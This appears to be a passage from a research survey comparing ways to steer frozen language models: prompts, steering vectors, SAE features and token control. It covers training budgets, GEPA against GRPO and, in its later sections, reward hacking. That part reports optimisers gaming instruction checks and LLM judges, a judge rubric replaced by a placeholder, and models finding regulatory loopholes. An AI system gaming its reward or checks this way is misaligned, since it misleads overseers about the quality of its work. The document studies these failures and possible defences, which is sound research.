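A fair comparison would use one open model with SAEs, such as Gemma 2 9B, and five controllers with the same number of trainable parameters. All five would read the same activations and act on the same schedule, first once per problem and then once per paragraph. Otherwise a difference in timing or controller size could be mistaken for a difference between interfaces. The tasks should include adding a concept, following an instruction that contains a number, solving competition problems and using software tools over many steps. Another task should require an attention pattern that the base model lacks, because Petrov and colleagues predict that prompts will fail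 in that case.

Researchers would then train each controller in two ways. To estimate expressivity, they would fine-tune a copy of the base model on every task and train the controllers to imitate it, adding data until the controllers stopped improving. The remaining KL divergence from the fine-tuned copy would measure how much of its behavior each interface could not reproduce. Zhang and colleagues measured soft prompts this way, but with different models and tasks from those used for steering vectors. For text, the result would only be a lower bound on expressivity, because gradient training doesn't work directly on words and a better prompt might always exist.

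They would also train fresh controllers from rewards alone, with the same number of rollouts for each interface. An interface that imitates the fine-tuned copy well but learns little from rewards has a training problem, which a better algorithm might solve. One that also imitates it poorly, even with a larger controller, probably isn't expressive enough for the task. The scores should be compared at equal accuracy on unrelated questions, because a stronger intervention can often increase control while damaging the model's other abilities. On current evidence, text would probably score highest on instructions with exact details, and adaptive steering on behaviour that the base model does not readily produce when asked.

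## How many trials each interface needs

Running the base model usually takes most of the compute needed to train a controller, so most papers measure training compute in rollouts. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026), an audit of methods that search for prompts, counts each evaluation of the system under a candidate prompt as one rollout. This count leaves out calls to any second model that writes or criticises the prompts, and it treats a one-line answer the same as a long session with software tools.

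A method that needs few rollouts may still need other data or training. Imitation needs reference answers, which Zhang and colleagues took from models already trained with reinforcement learning. A steering vector built from average differences needs no rewards, but someone has to collect examples with and without the behaviour. A controller that picks SAE features needs an SAE. Cho and colleagues used SAEs that Google DeepMind had already trained, so the compute for training their controller excludes SAE training, which takes the most compute. A developer who reuses one SAE for ten tasks can count a tenth of its training compute toward each.

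Access to gradients matters most when there is a reference answer, because backpropagation then computes how each number in a soft prompt or vector affects the probability of each token in that answer. With a reward instead, backpropagation computes only how to change the probability of the model's own answer, and the reward determines whether to raise or lower it.

The training budgets in earlier sections differ widely, but so do the tasks and the feedback.

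| Method | Interface | Training budget | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Tuning | Fixed soft prompt | Up to 8,000 calls | Error on labelled examples |
| Advisor Models | Text for each problem | 32,000 calls | One score per answer |
| Dialogue Action Tokens | Soft prompt for each turn | 120,000 conversations | Rewards for the conversation |
| Internal RL | Steering matrix held for many steps | Up to a million attempts | One reward per attempt |

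We can't rank the interfaces from these figures. It is better to start with how much a controller has to learn and how much it can learn from one trial.

### At most one bit per rollout

If a rollout succeeds with probability q, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when q is one half. For a baker's problem that the model solves one time in four, it is 0.81 bits. At one success in a hundred it is 0.08 bits, and at one in a million, the rate in Kobayashi and colleagues' navigation tasks before training, a bit takes about 47,000 attempts.

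The number of bits needed to identify one setting of an interface is the base-2 logarithm of the number of settings. The table uses Gemma 2's 256,128-token vocabulary and a 200-token answer.

| Choice | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of 16,384 SAE features, once | log₂ 16,384 | 14 |
| An arbitrary prompt of 20 tokens | 20 × 17.97 | About 360 |
| One of CoLA's 64 codes at every token | 200 × 6 | 1,200 |
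| One SAE feature at every token | 200 × 14 | 2,800 |
| One vocabulary entry at every token | 200 × 17.97 | About 3,600 |

A controller that starts with no preference among the settings therefore needs at least 14 pass-or-fail rollouts to identify the right feature, and at least 2,800 to identify a feature for every token. Real training rarely approaches these limits, because a rollout yields a full bit of information only if half of the remaining possibilities would have passed. If only one of the 16,384 features works, each failure rules out a single feature, and trying them in random order takes about 8,192 rollouts on average.

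GRPO wastes some of this information when every answer in a group receives the same reward, which *P²O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls advantage collapse. With eight attempts per problem, this happens 10 per cent of the time if the success rate is one in four and 92 per cent of the time if it is one in a hundred.

Other kinds of feedback carry more information. A score in whole percentage points has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits. A 200-token reference answer carries about 500 bits at the prediction loss that Jia and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, although many of those bits concern wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. A comment that names one missing document in a collection of a million carries about 20 bits.

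### How a good prior shrinks the search

The figures in the table assume that every setting is equally likely at the start and that only one works. Real controllers start with preferences, and many settings usually work. If m is the total probability that the untrained controller gives to settings that work, the information it still needs is about

log₂(1/m)

Suppose one in 50 hints that a language model generates for the baker's problem mentions subtracting the sold rolls. Then m is 0.02, and the 360 bits for an arbitrary prompt shrink to 5.6. Sampling hints from the model would produce a good one after about 50 attempts. This is the main reason a policy that acts through text can learn quickly despite its enormous action space.

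Token control benefits from the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that a 200-token answer contains perhaps ten real decisions. If each decision is a choice among three plausible tokens, specifying all ten choices takes 16 bits, and identifying their positions takes another 54. The total of 70 bits is a fiftieth of the figure in the table. A per-token controller also learns rules rather than a list of 200 choices, so it can learn a rule such as "encourage calculation after an intermediate result" from rollouts on many different problems.

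An SAE's list of features is another kind of prior, and Cho and colleagues' mask strengthens it by narrowing the list. If the mask leaves 100 features, each choice takes 6.6 bits instead of 14. Kobayashi and colleagues' controller makes fewer choices because it keeps each one for many steps.

Soft prompts and steering vectors have no finite list of settings. At a precision of 4 bits per number, a 20-row soft prompt for Gemma 2 2B would take about 184,000 bits to specify and a steering vector about 9,200. But Black-Box Tuning's 8,000 calls suggest that many settings work about equally well, so counting parameters greatly overstates how many trials these interfaces need.

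A prior can also point the wrong way, as a fluent controller's would in a search for RLPrompt's gibberish.

### How GEPA learns from written traces

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), introduced by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) in *GEPA*, uses the text of each rollout as well as its score. This text includes the instructions, the reasoning, any tool calls and their results, and often comments from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message. A policy-gradient method reduces all of this to one number. GEPA gives the text to a language model and asks it to rewrite the prompt.

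GEPA starts with a simple prompt and scores it on a set of validation problems. Each round then selects an existing prompt as a parent and runs it on three training problems. A reflection model takes the parent prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, diagnoses the failures, and writes a revised prompt (the mutation). GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three problems. If the average score rises, GEPA scores the new prompt on all the validation problems and adds it to the pool of possible parents. Otherwise, it discards the new prompt. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. In a system with several prompts, each round revises one of them.

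Parent prompts come from a Pareto front, which keeps prompts that score best on at least one validation problem, even if their average is poor. The table shows three prompts and three validation problems.

| Prompt | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GEPA drops prompt C because A does at least as well on every problem and better on one. A has the best score on two problems and B on one, so GEPA picks A as the parent two times in three and B one time in three. A greedy search would always pick A and might never use B's approach to the third problem. On four tasks, Pareto selection improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

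In one task, the model had to write a second search query after a first search had found part of the answer. The original prompt was one line naming the inputs and the output. The prompt GEPA learned through reflection includes an instruction to look for what the first search missed. It also includes an example in which the question is about a region's population, but the first document covers only one parish.

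### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B. GRPO trained small LoRA additions to the weights, with 24,000 rollouts per task. Scores are percentages.

| Task | What it tests | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
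| HoVer | Finding documents to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Answering without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average score is about 6 points higher than GRPO's. The paper's best-known claim, that GEPA uses up to 35 times fewer rollouts, comes from IFBench, where the search found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. That count leaves out the 2,915 rollouts that followed, and nobody could have known beforehand that they would bring no improvement. Over complete runs, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, and about 6 times fewer on average. IFBench is also a weak example because GEPA gained only 1.7 points there and GRPO lost 1.

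GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation. It needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts, the ones the reflection model could learn from, to reach its best prompt. The information argument makes such small numbers plausible, since each trace can contain far more than one bit.

HotpotQA and HoVer account for more than nine tenths of GEPA's lead over GRPO, which averages only 0.7 points on the other four tasks. On those two tasks, GEPA received feedback listing the relevant documents that the system had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. GRPO's training also seems to have worked badly on HotpotQA, where it gained only one point. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues tried several settings by hand, and training all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer left a similar gap, but other choices might have done better.

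### Later tests of GEPA

*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) questions whether the search needs a population of prompts. In its method, a teacher model reads feedback from the rollouts and repeatedly revises a single prompt. This matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. The result seems to conflict with the original GEPA tests, where Pareto selection helped, but a stronger teacher probably proposes fewer bad revisions for selection to correct. GRPO did better than both prompt-search methods on some interactive games.

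Singh, Gautam and colleagues (September 2026) removed the search in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*. For each task, they gave a coding agent a fixed set of 35 to 50 scored rollouts and asked it to write one prompt. The agent wrote programs to count errors across the whole set, then read the rollouts that looked most informative. The table gives success rates for GPT-5.4-mini, in per cent, with GEPA limited to the same training problems and about 120 rollouts.

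| Task | No added prompt | GEPA | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 56.7 | 74.0 | 83.3 |
| Retail customer service | 32.5 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| Telecom customer service | 19.2 | 17.5 | 39.2 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 60.7 | 51.3 |

GEPA scored 1.7 points below the baseline on telecom, which is well within the variation between runs, so it more likely learned nothing useful there than did harm. Doubling its budget produced the same prompt. One telecom problem required the agent to take a payment, which it did in none of the 50 rollouts. An action missing from every rollout is hard to notice in a batch of three rollouts but easy to find by counting actions across all of them. Each of the coding agent's prompts cost about $1.60, not including the rollouts, which already existed.

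*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, October 2026) reports nearly the reverse of the original pattern. GEPA raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8 to 90.4 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, using fewer than 450 rollouts in each case. On HotpotQA, with 1,220 rollouts, DeepSeek's score fell by an insignificant 0.6 points, and for Qwen the search returned the starting prompt. But this version of HotpotQA supplies the documents with the question, so there are no missing documents for the feedback to name. Both models also scored above 81 before optimisation, which left less to gain. Part of DeepSeek's improvement on MATH-500 came from formatting, as the share of responses with a readable boxed answer rose from 90.4 to 94.0 per cent.

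Giummarra and colleagues also explain why validation takes so many rollouts. If a search compares k prompts on n problems and none is truly better than the original, the winner will still appear better by about

(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in score on a single problem. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine prompts, 100 problems and a σ of 0.181, this is 3.8 points. The winning prompt's apparent gain was 1.3 points, which disappeared on the test. Halving this noise would take four times as many validation problems.

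A method that learns from few rollouts can also easily overfit to them. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for command-line tasks grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. It consisted mostly of lessons about particular training tasks and transferred badly to new ones. A poor starting prompt can also be an obstacle. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports that GEPA, starting from a defective prompt, lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 23.8 to 13.5 per cent, while a method that tested explicit hypotheses about the cause of the errors reached 87.6 per cent.

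### Combining prompt search with weight training

Prompt search tends to improve quickly and then level off. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) reports this pattern when evolving prompts for a frozen model. The paper's method, E-SPL, trains the model's weights while it evolves the prompts, so the base model doesn't stay frozen.

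In each round, E-SPL runs several prompts on the same problems. A policy gradient updates the weights by comparing each answer's score with the average for the same problem and prompt. E-SPL also uses these rollouts to rank the prompts, and a rating system borrowed from competitive games combines the rankings over many rounds as the model changes. A frozen copy of the model then reads the best prompt's rollouts and edits that prompt. Because the prompt search reuses the rollouts from weight training, it needs few additional trials.

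With DeepSeek-V3.1, E-SPL scored 60.6 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 56.3 for reinforcement learning alone. After training on AIME problems, it scored 45.1 on the harder BeyondAIME set, compared with 38.8. Tripling GRPO's group size improved its results by only about 1 per cent, so more rollouts alone were not enough to match E-SPL.

P²O uses prompts only during training. Lu and colleagues first find the problems that the model solves at most once in six attempts. GEPA searches for prompts that help with these, and the model answers them again with a prompt attached. The weight update then treats each answer as a response to the original question alone, so the model learns to answer without the prompt. A filter excludes tokens whose probability changes too much when the prompt is removed.

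After training with P²O on 5,000 difficult problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 63.0 per cent on six mathematics tests. With GRPO, it averaged 54.9 per cent using the same total number of rollouts and 54.7 per cent using 50 per cent more. The model did its own reflection in this version of P²O, so the gain did not come from a stronger teacher. This can work because a prompt that raises the success rate on a problem from one in a hundred to one in four makes each rollout carry ten times as much information.

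*On-Policy Self-Distillation via Prompt Optimization* follows a similar cycle, using GEPA to find prompts and then training the weights to reproduce their effect. It also beats GEPA alone. The trained part could instead be a steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte trained one to imitate prompting, so a developer could use text to learn from feedback and then store the result in a vector.

### Text or richer feedback

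GEPA differs from GRPO in at least two ways. It both acts through text and learns from it, and comparing the methods can't show which difference matters more. This affects the choice of interface because, if GEPA's advantage comes from the text feedback, a controller for steering vectors or SAE features might share it.

Several results suggest that GEPA's lead came from its feedback. The lead was concentrated in the two tasks where the comments name missing documents. Advisor Models also acts through text but learns from scores alone, and it needed 32,000 calls, although learning a policy for every input is harder than finding one prompt. Zhang, Chen and Stadie tested frozen-model prompt search on questions that require a search engine, including some from HotpotQA. Their reflection model received the rollouts and final rewards but no list of missing documents. Reinforcement learning beat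 prompt search by 44.2 per cent to 34.0, whereas GEPA beat reinforcement learning on HotpotQA. The models and search systems were different, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) kept the text interface fixed and varied what the reflection model could read. Across five datasets, showing it three failed answers at a time improved the test score by 8.0 points on average, while showing it only the task description and the current prompt improved the score by 1.4. Feedback may not explain the whole difference, because a third version gained 4.5 points without showing the reflection model any examples. In that version, the search tested the model's prompts on a few problems before accepting them.

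One dataset, LiveBench-Math, also dominates the averages. Without it, reading failures gained 1.5 points and the blind search with extra testing gained 2.5. The comparison includes only one search per method on each dataset, and the methods used different numbers of rollouts. These results suggest that examples of failure help a great deal on some tasks, and that on others a language model can guess good prompts and the search needs only scores to choose among them.

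Feedback can also change how a search behaves without clearly improving its result. In a small experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), an optimiser was given a list of the answers its last edit had fixed or broken. Its next edits changed the correctness of 3.1 examples per round, compared with 5.2 without the list. More cautious edits are useful late in a search but may slow it down at the start.

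Text has one advantage that isn't due to feedback, which is that a reflection model can write a prompt directly but can't write 2,304 useful numbers. SAE features fall in between, because the model could read a failed answer and choose a feature by its label, if the label is accurate.

### A matched experiment

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a text prompt and a steering vector for the same frozen model under each of three kinds of feedback: the score alone, the score with the full trace, and the score with the trace and an evaluator's comments. Both should start from the same behaviour, so researchers would first train the vector to imitate the starting prompt. Every condition should have the same number of rollouts, counting those used for validation, and the same number of calls to the reflection model.

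For the text prompt, the reflection model would write revisions based on the feedback it received. In the score-only condition, it would see only the earlier prompts and their scores. The vector needs an extra step to use written feedback. The reflection model would turn the feedback into a temporary hint, the base model would try the problem again with the hint, and training would make successful answers more likely without it, as P²O does with weights. In the score-only condition, GRPO would train the vector directly. A control condition should use comments from unrelated problems, since extra text or a second attempt might help whatever the comments say.

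The tasks should include document retrieval, where feedback can include exactly what is missing, and competition mathematics, where the only feedback is whether the answer is right. The main result would be the number of rollouts each condition needs to reach a preset score, averaged over several runs and checked on unseen problems.

If comments cut the rollouts needed by a similar factor for both interfaces, the feedback explains most of GEPA's advantage. If the text prompt learns much faster even from scores alone, the language model's prior over sensible prompts explains it. The existing results suggest that feedback would matter most on retrieval, and that the prior would matter most on tasks where a good instruction is easy to guess. If comments help the text prompt but not the vector, then converting a comment into a single direction loses too much of its content.

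## How each interface is exposed to reward hacking

A controller that learns quickly from its score also picks up behavior that the score wrongly rewards. In the baker's problem, for example, it can get the full reward for muddled reasoning that happens to end in 18.

The earlier results give mixed support to the common view that a broader interface makes reward hacking worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to powerful policies that search hard enough to reach behaviour the proxy reward scores wrongly. If so, a controller with a short list of actions should be safer than one that can produce any text. CoLA, with its 64 latent actions, held up better than an ordinary model when both were trained without a KL penalty, but FSRL's adapter learned style-hacking even though it acted at only one layer.

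### A limit on the proxy gap

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works out how much of the common view is provable. The paper is theoretical and has no new experiments on language models. For a policy π, let Ĵ(π) be the average proxy reward and J(π) the average quality that people want, on the same scale. The proxy gap is

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

Suppose that the proxy's error on a single answer always lies within a range of width M. If π₀ is the starting policy and d is the KL divergence of π from π₀, then

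|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M√(d/2)

The proof has two steps. Moving from π₀ to π changes the average error by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(d/2).

With M = 1 and d = 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 0.1. But total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once d reaches 2, and Zhou and colleagues' value-guided decoding moved further than that from the base model. The bound also limits only the change in the gap, and the gap may already be large before training.

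Wahi also proves that if one interface includes another, the broader one's worst case is at least as bad. Every policy available through the narrower interface is also available through the broader one, so the largest gap cannot shrink. For the exact inclusions between interfaces, this means that the worst soft prompt is at least as bad as the worst text prompt of the same length, and the worst steering vector is at least as bad as the worst single SAE feature at the same layer and on the same schedule. The worst case for unrestricted next-token control is at least as bad as for any other interface.

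The result doesn't rank text prompts against SAE features, because neither interface includes the other. It also concerns the worst policy that exists, which training may never find. Searching through a narrow interface can reach an exploit sooner than searching through a broad one.

### A nearby policy with a larger gap

Distance from the base model is a poor guide when the interfaces aren't nested. Suppose the base model writes three solutions to the baker's problem equally often. All three are worthless, but the second happens to end in 18, so the true rewards are 0, 0 and 0 and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 0, as in Wahi's counterexample. Interfaces A and B each allow the base policy and one alternative.

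| Policy | First solution | Second solution | Third solution | KL from base | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| A's alternative | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| B's alternative | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

A's alternative is about 20 times as far from the base policy in KL divergence as B's, but it moves probability away from the answer that the proxy overrates. The largest gap possible through A is therefore the base policy's 0.333, compared with 0.400 through B. The bound on the gap's growth holds in both cases. It is 0.37 for A's alternative, where the gap shrinks, and 0.08 for B's, where the gap grows by 0.07.

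A second example has five possible answers. The base model gives them probabilities of 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 per cent, and their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. One proxy overrates the two rarest answers. Another scores the most common answer at 0.9, although its true quality is 0.

Wahi compares a flexible optimiser with a restricted one. The flexible optimiser can set any probabilities, subject to a KL penalty, and its solution has the same form as the best policy for token control. The restricted optimiser can only shift the probabilities along one fixed direction, with a coefficient between −2 and 2, like a steering vector with a capped strength. The table gives the average true quality, calculated from the paper's numbers.

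| Optimiser | Proxy overrates rare answers | Proxy overrates the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Flexible, best penalty | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Flexible, weakest penalty (β = 0.05) | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Restricted, coefficient at its limit | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The restriction helps when overrated answers are rare, because the optimiser can't concentrate on them. It doesn't protect against an overrated answer that is common, and in that case the restricted optimiser has the worst result in the table. The harmful setting is also closer to the base model than the helpful one, with a KL divergence of 0.44 against 1.22. Even a narrow interface is therefore dangerous if it can easily make an overrated answer more common.

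### Hacking through text prompts

The clearest evidence for text comes from methods that search for prompts. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, compared two of these methods on 148 difficult instructions from IFEval, using GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o. TextGrad repeatedly criticises and revises a prompt. PrefPO compares the outputs of two prompts against written criteria and revises the prompt with the worse output.

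A separate judge, GPT-4.1, looked for prompts that gamed IFEval's automatic checks. When one user asked for at least 50 sentences, TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. Other prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200, or banned words the user hadn't mentioned. Such changes give the model a margin for error on the check, but they restrict the answer in ways the user didn't ask for.

Singhal and colleagues also measured prompt hygiene, their term for how easily people could read and maintain the prompts. The measures include length, repeated phrases, similarity to the original prompt, and a six-point rating that combines readability, specification quality and maintainability. PrefPO-Minimal is a version that tells the rewriter to make as few changes as possible.

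| Prompt | Flagged as hacking | All 20 answers pass | Length relative to original | Similarity to original | Rating out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 0%, by selection | 1 | 1 | 5.50 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 | 0.13 | 2.76 |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 | 0.20 | 5.16 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 | 0.42 | 5.26 |

TextGrad and PrefPO use the same interface, base model and rewriter, and they pass about equally often, but the judge flagged TextGrad for hacking more than twice as often. So the search method can matter a lot even when the interface stays the same. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO hacks less because it revises only the losing prompt, so its changes build on each other less, but they did not test this.

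The absolute rates are less reliable than the difference. The judge flagged 12.8 per cent of unoptimised prompts, and an answer of exactly 65 sentences does satisfy a request for at least 50. People also rated PrefPO's prompts higher, at 3.53 against 2.60 on a sample of ten instructions, although the raters often disagreed.

Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a production case in which a higher score brought no improvement. A system reviewed contracts, and a language model judged whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. An automatic optimiser changed the system's prompt so that every explanation began with stock vocabulary the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The explanations were scored on test sets of fewer than 20 cases each, so the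 percentages are rough, but repeated runs usually differed by at most one case, far too little to explain the rise.

In another of Wahi's loops, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped producing readable ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. This happened to lower the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the selection rule promoted the broken prompt. Only a human check caught the mistake.

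Trained controllers can exploit judges too. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained small language models to write instructions that raise a judge's scores for a frozen model. The scores rose for all three frozen models they tested.

### Training the weights against sampling a frozen model

If broader control leads to more hacking, training a model's weights should find more exploits than searching with the weights frozen. Liu, Mou and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), using SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations, on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents, as they were before authorities closed known loopholes. The other 40 contain loopholes the researchers planted, half in realistic settings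 and half in invented worlds.

The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. It is never told to look for loopholes. A second language model works out the plan's consequences and calculates a score. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule that closes it, and the search continues. Each method gets 60 rollouts per rule system. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

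| Method | Historical | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the weights | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Sampling 60 plans independently | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the historical regulations and had the highest share of strategies matching a known loophole, at 90.85 per cent. Its lead disappeared on the planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues explain that real regulations have several interacting weaknesses, while a planted system has one main weakness, so there is less to gain from continuing to adapt after a patch closes it.

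All three alternatives search over plans written by the frozen model and none trains a controller, so the comparison doesn't rank the five interfaces. Independent sampling alone found more than half of the historical loopholes, which shows how much hacking is possible without any training.

The study's best-known figure is a 25-fold gap between the trained model and repeated prompting in one social-media example. Repeated prompting reached a maximum score of 720, which puts the trained model at about 18,000. Wahi warns against treating this as a general multiplier for reinforcement learning. The figure comes from a single rule system, and it compares reinforcement learning with repeated prompting, the method that found the fewest historical loopholes. The points also have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to every plan's score would lower the ratio to about 11 without any change in behaviour.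 Reinforcement learning found 1.4 times as many historical loopholes as repeated prompting and 1.1 times as many as independent sampling.

### Which exploit comes first

A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces the exploit and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction that researchers can make before training. They define a pattern's exposure as

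exposure = N · p · f

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and f is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4 per cent of answers and passes half the time earns 5.1 undeserved rewards per step. One that appears in 1 per cent of answers and passes 90 per cent of the time earns 2.3. The first should win, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

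Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using seven language models as judges. Some judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns under study, so the researchers planted the patterns by adding known amounts of each to an earlier round of fine-tuning.

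Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest acceptance rate in six of those runs and the highest starting frequency in two. No pattern in the main runs took over with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded answers per step. Six further runs used only two planted patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure had either a lower acceptance rate or a lower starting frequency than the other. The pattern with higher exposure took over in all six.

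Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20 per cent of the answers and 0.7 if it accepts 64 per cent. On a hard problem, the exploit is often the only answer in its group that earns a reward, so training strengthens it much more than on an easier one.

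The prediction covers only the first exploit. In several runs, another pattern later replaced it because the judge accepted the new pattern more often and the policy still produced it occasionally. The experiments also used known patterns and trained the weights of one small model, so they don't test controllers directly.

### What exposure implies for the five interfaces

With a frozen base model, the starting frequency of a pattern depends on what the untrained controller does. If the controller takes action a with probability π(a), then

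p = Σₐ π(a) · P(pattern | a)

Even before training, the choice of interface can therefore affect which exploit comes first. Suppose the base model stops after "Thought process:" once in 5,000 answers and the judge accepts 61 per cent of such answers, as one of Lyu and colleagues' judges did. With 256 answers per step, the exposure is 0.03. If early exploration with steering vectors raises the share of these answers to 2 per cent, exposure rises to 3.1, which is above the level at which patterns began to take over in their experiments.

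Interventions inside the model are especially likely to have this effect, because steering too strongly breaks the text. A controller that explores this way gives training many chances to reinforce broken text that the judge accepts. A fluent text controller rarely causes broken text, but it can easily ask for confident claims, longer answers or favoured phrases. Its first exploit is more likely to resemble the stock vocabulary in Wahi's contract system. A token controller that starts with no bias produces exactly what the base model does, so it is initially as exposed as the base model. These predictions follow from the formula, but nobody has yet tested them across interfaces.

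A fixed prompt or constant vector acts on every answer, so a single update that introduces an exploit can spread it across the whole task. A per-input controller could limit the exploit to problems where it increases the reward, which does less damage but may be harder to notice.

### Penalties and caps

A KL penalty works well against rare exploits but badly against common ones. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the probability of each answer with reward r by exp(r/β), then rescales. Suppose an exploit gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. At β = 0.5, an exploit that starts at one in a million rises only to about seven in a million, but one that starts at 5 per cent rises to 28 per cent.

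Liu and colleagues tested KL penalties of five strengths on three of the historical rule systems and found that the penalties hardly affected hacking. The model found between 67 and 73 per cent of the known loopholes with a penalty and 70 per cent without one. This may be because the model already tended to write plans that use loopholes, as the results for independent sampling suggest. Training also lasted only ten rounds, so the policy may not have moved far enough for the penalty to matter. The best defence they tried was reducing the randomness of sampling, which made the model explore less and lowered the share of loopholes it found to 57 per cent.

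When the base model is frozen, a KL penalty on the text that a trained controller writes also limits how far the answers can move from those the untrained controller would have produced. The base model responds to a given action in the same way before and after the controller is trained, so its answers cannot diverge more than the controller's actions do (a case of the data-processing inequality). How much protection this gives depends on the penalty's weight, β. Alazraki and colleagues settled on a weak penalty when they tuned their training, which let the instructions move far from ordinary text.

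Capping the biases gives token control a similar but weaker guarantee. If the biases at one step lie within a range of width w, the KL divergence at that step is at most w²/8. The bias of 1.5 that An and colleagues used limits the divergence to 0.28 per token, but over 200 tokens the limit adds up to 56, which is too large for the bound on the proxy gap to be useful. Keeping the total at 0.02 would require biases within a range of about 0.03, which would barely affect the text.

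A cap on a steering or SAE coefficient limits the length of the added vector, but the later layers determine how much the answer changes. SAE features also need different strengths, so one cap is too loose for some and too tight for others. A cap can still prevent the broken text that very strong steering produces.

### Edit limits, barred actions and independent tests

An edit limit restricts how much a prompt can change without directly restricting what the model does, since one added sentence can change every answer and a long addition may have no effect. PrefPO-Minimal's instruction to make few changes lowered the share of flagged prompts by about six points, but it also lowered the strict pass rate by about seven.

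Wahi's production system limits the number of edits and added examples in each round. It also rejects any prompt that no longer produces the required output format, even if a language model has approved the change. Over about 50 rounds, these fixed checks blocked or reversed 13 changes, including six that had lowered the pass rate. But Wahi points out that one edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up to a large change.

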